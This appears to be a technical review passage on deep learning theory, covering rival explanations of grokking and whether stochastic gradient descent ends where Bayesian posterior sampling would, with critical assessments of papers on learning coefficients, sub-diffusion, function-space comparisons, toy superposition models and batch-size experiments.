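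The result depends on the architecture and the task. In an attention model without layer normalisation, the exponent was about twice as large. Layer normalisation, which weakens the link between the size of the weights and the function they compute, changed the effect. The delay at high norms did not fully replicate on sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few hidden input bits. Truong and colleagues also cite work by Golechha in which networks grokked on images and film reviews without weight decay, while their weight norms rose.

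### Features that are slow to learn

The remaining rival explanation relies on neither λ nor weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a lazy network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They expect generalisation to be delayed when the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that test loss falls together with training loss.

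*Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered linear models, reports that smaller initial weights or larger targets can remove the delay before generalisation. Both changes make a network less lazy, which supports the view that the delay comes from lazy training. This may also explain why fixing the weight norm at a high value slowed grokking, since larger weights tend to make a network lazier. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier and colleagues, 2025) combines the lazy-training and weight-norm accounts. In it, a fast phase takes the network to the lazy solution, and weight decay then moves it slowly towards one with a smaller norm.

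Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model that groks without weight decay or noise. Each label y is 1 or −1. The input has one useful component, cy, where c is small, and d irrelevant components of ordinary size. The model multiplies the useful component by a product of two weights uv, and each irrelevant one by a single weight. With n training examples and d slightly below n, the irrelevant components can fit most of the labels by chance, and they do so quickly. The contribution of the useful component, q = cuv, then grows according to

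dq/dt = 2cρq(1 − q), with ρ = 1 − d/n

which has the same logistic form as the growth of a mode in a deep linear network.

For n = 400, d = 360 and c = 0.01, a test accuracy of 95% requires q = 0.83. Reaching that value from q = 0.001 takes about 4,250 units of time, or a tenth as long with c = 0.1. With c = 0.01, weight decay above about 0.00017 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. In simulations by Gning and Dohmatob, the model groks at the predicted times and fails to reach the target when weight decay is too strong.

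Without weight decay, this model has only one zero-loss solution, q = 1 with all the irrelevant weights at zero, so there is no second solution whose λ could be compared with it. The early state has high training accuracy but not zero loss, and the delay occurs because training is slow to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle. If d exceeds n, the irrelevant components can fit the labels exactly, in which case the gradient vanishes and the model stays at about chance accuracy on new data. Delayed generalisation therefore doesn't require a preference for low λ, though modular addition may still involve one.

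### Direction and timing

Cullen and colleagues use λ to determine which solution the posterior prefers. They don't claim that this Bayesian argument predicts when the switch from memorising to generalising happens, and they attribute the timing to the optimiser.

A Bayesian learner would not show this delay, which comes from the path the optimiser takes. With about 1,120 training examples and equal losses, a gap of 10 in λ would give odds of roughly 10³⁰ to one for the generalising solution, ignoring smaller terms. The learner would have these odds as soon as it had seen the data.

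The rival accounts predict the timing of grokking better. The norm formula predicts the remaining delay before a network generalises, using measurements taken just after it memorises its data, with an average error of about 35%. The slow-feature model gives an explicit time for its own simple task.

A useful next experiment would be to estimate the LLC in the runs with a fixed norm. If the LLC fell as the networks generalised at every norm, shrinking weights could not explain the fall. In grokking, a test for attraction to low λ that uses starting points of equal loss would also have to match their norms and initial features.

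## Whether SGD ends where Bayesian sampling would

A Bayesian learner would skip the delay in grokking, but it might still end at the same kind of solution as SGD. Researchers have compared the two end points in theory and by sampling. The theory is simplest at a nondegenerate minimum.

### Minima with curvature in every direction

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study SGD with a constant learning rate near a minimum, where gradient noise keeps the weights moving. They make four assumptions:

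- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is the same everywhere near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous equation to describe them.
- The loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. If the noise and the curvature have the same axes, the weights have variance ηv/(2Bc) in a direction with curvature c, where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and v is the variance of the gradient on one example in that direction. The Bayesian posterior for n examples and a flat prior has variance 1/(nc) in the same direction. The two variances are equal if η = 2B/(nv), which is 0.004 for 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and v = 1.

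One learning rate can match the posterior in all directions only if v is the same in all of them. But at an exact fit with label noise, v is proportional to c, so SGD spreads equally far in every direction, while the posterior spreads ten times as far in a direction of curvature 0.01 as in one of curvature 1. Mandt and colleagues therefore also consider multiplying the gradient by a matrix chosen to bring SGD's distribution as close as possible to the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) states that ordinary SGD samples from a tempered posterior if the gradient noise is constant and equally strong in every direction.

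The calculation fails in degenerate directions, where c is zero. The posterior then spreads along the direction until the prior or the higher-order terms of the loss limit it. If v is also zero, the formula for SGD becomes 0/0, and SGD may stop or drift, as it did in the toy landscapes. A quadratic approximation also describes only one minimum, so it cannot predict how SGD divides its time among several.

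### Weights that move ever more slowly

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the result to degenerate minima, starting from how far the weights travel. On a flat surface, isotropic noise moves a particle a distance that grows as the square root of time, so doubling the distance takes four times as long. Late in training, the weights often travel more slowly than this, which physicists call sub-diffusion.

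Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare SGD to a particle moving through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss. They define the spectral dimension d_s by how quickly the particle reaches new places: the volume it has visited after time t grows as t^(d_s/2). If the pore volume within a distance R grows as R^D, the visited volume matches it when R grows as t^(d_s/(2D)). This is the Alexander–Orbach relation from the physics of porous media. Hennick and De Baerdemacker put λ in place of D, so the distance R that the weights have travelled obeys

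R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

They also argue that d_s cannot exceed λ in the long run, so the exponent is at most 1/2, its value for ordinary diffusion.

The substitution is doubtful, because D measures how volume grows with distance and λ measures how it grows with loss. The paper acknowledges this difference but treats the two as equivalent for its purposes. They are not equivalent for the loss w₁² with w₂ free. Isotropic noise then spreads the weights along a line, so R grows as t^(1/2) and d_s is 1. But λ is 1/2, so d_s exceeds λ and the formula predicts that R grows in proportion to t. The formula gives the right exponent if D is 1, the dimension of the line.

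Another result in the paper uses λ more directly. With weak isotropic noise and no slope, the average time to leave a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume divided by the product of the noise strength and a measure of how easily the particle reaches an exit. The volume scales as ε^λ, where ε is the highest loss in the region. At ε = 0.01, all else equal, SGD would therefore take about a hundred times as long to leave a region with λ = 10 as one with λ = 11. This estimate assumes isotropic noise, which SGD lacks.

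### How well the power law fits

The main experiments used language models that others had trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training the language models for 1,000 steps with batches of 16. They gave each classifier a new output layer for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images. They fitted that layer with Adam, then ran SGD for 2,000 steps with batches of 128. The learning rate for SGD was 0.00001 throughout.

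| Model | Exponent of R(t) | Fitted d_s | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 21.4 | 32 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.004 | 0.62 | 73.5 |
| VGG-16 | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 159.7 |

The fits are close, with an r² of 0.98 for the language models and about 1 for the classifiers, but they do not test the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured the slope of log R against log t and multiplied it by 2λ to get d_s, so a different λ would have changed d_s without affecting the fit. Finding d_s below λ therefore only means that the slope was below 1/2.

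The runs were also too short to show long-run behaviour. A thousand steps at this learning rate amount to 0.01 units of time, in which gradient descent covers only 1% of the distance to the minimum in a direction of curvature 1. For the ResNets, an exponent of 0.004 means the distance grows by about 3% between step 1 and step 2,000. A power law this flat is practically indistinguishable from logarithmic growth. The exponent for TinyStories-33M is close to that of ordinary diffusion. When TinyStories-1M was trained with Adam instead, its exponent was 0.57, above the supposed limit.

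Smaller networks trained from scratch provide a better test. On 10,000 MNIST images, split equally between training and testing, 50 copies of one network differed only in their initial weights. They trained for 100 epochs with batches of 256 and η = 0.001. The estimates of λ lay between 18.4 and 23.8, but the fitted d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5, which corresponds to exponents between about −0.01 and 0.33. λ therefore explained almost none of the variation in how the weights slowed down. (A negative d_s has no physical meaning, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute it to negative estimates of λ early in training.)

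They also trained other fully connected networks on MNIST for 250 epochs, and nine convolutional and residual networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. d_s was below λ in every result they list for these networks. The larger CIFAR-10 networks moved faster than ordinary diffusion at first and slowed later. In grokking runs with small batches, the weights and the estimated λ made sudden jumps, which the equation cannot produce.

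With large batches and low learning rates, MNIST networks that had travelled farther also had a higher λ. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the networks started near a degenerate saddle and became less degenerate as they moved away. Across the MNIST settings tested, λ averaged 12.5 with SGD and 3.1 with Adam, yet test accuracy was higher with SGD (94.1% against 90.4%). Each λ estimate comes from a single chain of 400 samples, with no early samples discarded, so the estimates probably leave out much of the contribution of flatter directions.

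Training can slow down without noise or a degenerate minimum. For example, a classifier with one weight w and the loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has no minimum. Once w is large, gradient descent without noise increases w at a rate of about e^(−w), so w grows as the logarithm of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report no noiseless runs that could distinguish this slowing from diffusion among pores.

### The claim of a tempered posterior

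The theory also describes the distribution that SGD settles into. Its equation contains a fractional time derivative, which makes the current motion depend on the past but does not affect the steady state. If the diffusion strength is a single number D within a region, the steady-state density there is proportional to exp(−L/D), in suitable units. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior for n examples is proportional to exp(−nL). Within the region, SGD would therefore behave like a Bayesian learner that had seen 1/D examples instead of n.

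Hennick and De Baerdemacker set D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion. They interpret this as faster diffusion where λ is low. This is true for ξ above 1, but their experiment uses ξ = 0.5, and the formula then gives slower diffusion where λ is low. For example, raising λ/d_s from 2 to 3 at that ξ raises D from 4 to 16.

Each of the main assumptions is open to question:

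- **Large batches.** The theory assumes them so that errors in estimating the gradient do not dominate the motion. The language models trained with batches of 16.
- **Diffusion of nearly equal strength in every direction.** The supporting lemma takes the noise covariance to be η/B times the Hessian. It shows that the difference between this matrix and a multiple of the identity matrix goes to zero as η/B does. But all the noise goes to zero in that limit, whatever its shape. If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the noise variance is a hundred times larger in the first at every learning rate and batch size.
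- **A steady state.** While R keeps growing as a power of t, the weights have not settled, so the power law and the steady state cannot both hold over the same period. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could keep the weights circulating for good. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker add "if it exists" to the claim about the steady state.

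The result is also local. It assumes that D, and therefore λ, is constant within the region, so it doesn't determine how SGD divides its time between regions with different λ. Watanabe's theorem is about how the Bayesian posterior divides its mass between such regions.

To test the claim, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 512 points from two interleaved half-moons. They ran SGD from 500 random starts for 200 epochs, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, and dropped the runs that failed to converge. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), then clustered the solutions and compared the probability each method gave to each cluster. SGD gave one cluster more probability than the posterior did, but after tempering the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

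Two choices made this agreement easier to reach. They picked ξ by checking which value brought the predicted distribution closest to the observed one. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, so the sampler was unlikely to reach a region that SGD had missed, and its bias toward low λ may come partly from where it started. SGD itself ran for only 800 steps at η = 0.01, or eight units of time, which is too short for directions of low curvature to settle. The experiment shows that tempering can make the two sets of shares agree in one small case. Testing the theory as a prediction would require fixing ξ in advance and starting the sampler independently of SGD.

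### Comparing functions instead of weights

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoid the problem of sampling weights by comparing how often SGD and Bayesian sampling each find a given function, whatever weights compute it. Their Bayesian distribution is what you would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that classify every training example correctly. This search is infeasible with thousands of examples, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, which exactly matches a Bayesian network whose layers are infinitely wide.

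In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions are possible. They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

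SGD and Bayesian sampling found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The remaining SGD runs, about 23,000, ended at functions that never appeared among the million Bayesian samples. Under either method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and the two methods' probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

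The agreement was similar for Adam and Adagrad, two variants of SGD, and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing. It was weaker but still clear for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The functions found using the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitely small steps may explain this low figure.

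This is the best evidence here that the volume of good parameters explains most of what SGD learns, but the number 913 makes the agreement look more detailed than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were approximately independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of error rates for single images. Two methods with high error rates on the same few images will therefore give similar probabilities to hundreds of functions.

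The comparison also reveals little about λ. Two networks that assign the same labels to 100 images count as one function, even if one has many dead neurons and the other has none. The random search measures the total volume of weights that compute a function, over the whole prior, whereas λ describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. A function can therefore occupy a large volume without having an especially low λ.

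### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* examines both the posterior and SGD in a small network where λ is known exactly at several critical points. The network compresses six input features, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has a vector in the plane, and at the important critical points some or all of these vectors form a regular polygon. The network represents all six features at the hexagon but ignores one at the pentagon.

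| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the unused feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes three parameters that are free in the pentagon (two weights and a bias), so its λ is higher by 3/2. With little data, the posterior should concentrate on the pentagon despite its higher loss, and with more data it should switch to the hexagon. The researchers calculated that the switch would occur at about 600 examples, and in their posterior samples it occurred between 600 and 700.

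The smaller terms of the free energy formula matter at this size. Without them, the values in the table put the switch at about 445 examples, or about 1,010 if the loss includes the factor of ½ in the paper's probability model.

The SGD runs used 1,000 training examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Some runs started near a four-sided critical point and lasted 4,500 epochs. Another 400 started at samples from the posterior for 100 examples and lasted 5,000 epochs. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the loss values of the known critical points, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. Some runs went from a four-sided arrangement to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a positive bias.

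But the researchers never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this is the clearest switch in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would already favour the hexagon. The researchers suggest that a barrier or a long distance may separate the two regions, or that the jump is possible but very unlikely at each step. The same points are therefore important for both SGD and the posterior in this network, but an SGD run can stop at one where little posterior probability remains.

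They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which the posterior should make every move between critical regions that SGD makes, each at some number of examples. The posterior may also make moves that SGD does not. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the moves they list and is inconclusive for those two. Because training lowers the loss, the hypothesis mainly requires λ to rise at each move. The transformer stages in which the loss and the estimated LLC both fell are therefore evidence against it as a general rule, unless the estimates were wrong.

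### Switching the noise down during training

The comparisons so far don't show how much gradient noise affects where SGD ends. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) tests this by changing the batch size. It distinguishes training that repeats a fixed dataset from training that uses each example once, as developers commonly do with large language models.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, which contains five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. They also trained ConvNext-T for ten passes through ImageNet, randomly changing the images to imitate a single pass. When the networks saw fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When they repeated a small dataset, larger batches did better at first, but smaller batches eventually reached a lower test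 loss.

Training with less noise might lower the loss because noise sends a network towards a different and worse solution, or because noise only disturbs its progress along the same path. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model that had used batches of 512 from the start. For the ResNet-18 there was no delay. Switching from large to small batches had the reverse effect.

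Similar losses do not guarantee similar functions, so they also compared predictions. For each test input, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' predicted probabilities. In the image experiment, one network switched from batches of 32 to batches of 512 after 1,500 of its 12,000 steps. After the switch, it differed from a low-noise network at equal loss about as much as two low-noise networks with different random starts differed from each other. A network that did not switch differed more. The result for GPT-2-small was similar.

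Vyas and colleagues' Golden Path hypothesis is that SGD in single-pass training follows the path of noiseless gradient descent with some added disturbance. They limit the claim to functions and losses, and write that a simple version for weights is false because of permutation symmetries, dead neurons and structural differences.

Vyas and colleagues support the hypothesis with a theorem for convex quadratic losses, where the average position of SGD is exactly that of gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites a related proof by Paquette and colleagues for high-dimensional convex problems. These results do not rule out stochastic collapse. The theorem by Vyas and colleagues assumes noise of constant strength, while collapse requires noise that fades near an invariant set. Also, the average position still follows gradient descent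 even at a saddle where almost every run collapses.

The experiments compare two nonzero noise levels that differ by a factor of 8 or 16. If both are below the threshold at which the network loses an important feature, switching between them could not reveal a collapse that stronger noise would cause.

### Training on the full batch

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, remove the random batches altogether. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the whole dataset at every step. When they randomly altered the images during training, it reached 95.67% test accuracy, as good as a carefully tuned SGD run. That version still has randomness in its images. Two other comparisons have none in the full-batch runs:

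| Training set | SGD, 117,000 steps | Full batch, 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 84.32% with standard settings, 90.07% when tuned | 89.17% |
| Ten fixed altered copies of CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.11% |

The full-batch runs in the table used gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step, and a penalty that discourages large gradients on small groups of images. This penalty has much the same effect as the entropic term of SGD. Simply training for longer with full batches on the enlarged dataset reached only 88.44%. The study therefore shows that random batches are unnecessary for good accuracy on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that the bias they create is unimportant, because Geiping and colleagues replaced the noise with an explicit version of one of its average effects.

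This also helps reconcile the study with the repeated-data experiments of Vyas and colleagues, in which small batches did help. Ordinary large-batch training lacks most of the entropic bias, but the full-batch runs in the table restore it.

### Which claims about degeneracy are at risk

Evidence that gradient noise matters little would most weaken the claim that the noise draws SGD towards nearby simpler networks. If small batches had pushed useful features close to zero in the runs of Vyas and colleagues, those features would have needed time to regrow after the switch to lower noise, as a suppressed mode does in a deep linear network. The networks instead returned quickly to the low-noise path, which suggests that the extra noise had erased little that the low-noise networks used.

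This does not rule out collapsed neurons. The function can stay the same when two neurons become identical or an unneeded one dies, so comparing predictions would not detect the collapse. Similarly, on the identity task, SGD changed both layers substantially while the network computed almost the same function throughout. GPT-2-small also trained for only about 4,800 steps, while Chen and colleagues counted collapsed neurons mostly after 100,000 steps or more of training on repeated data.

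The claim that SGD ends at the more degenerate of equally good solutions is at risk only if it assumes that noise selects those solutions. Gradient descent without noise can also favour solutions that occupy a large volume, because more random starting points may lead to them. The results of Mingard and colleagues fit this kind of bias. The experiments of Vyas and colleagues fit it too, since networks trained with different amounts of noise would get the same bias from their architecture and initial weights.

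Slowing near degenerate saddles doesn't depend on noise either. Deep linear networks show the same plateaus under gradient descent without noise, and adding noise mainly changes how long the plateaus last. The evidence also doesn't affect the proof that SGD cannot leave an invariant set, which holds for every batch size.
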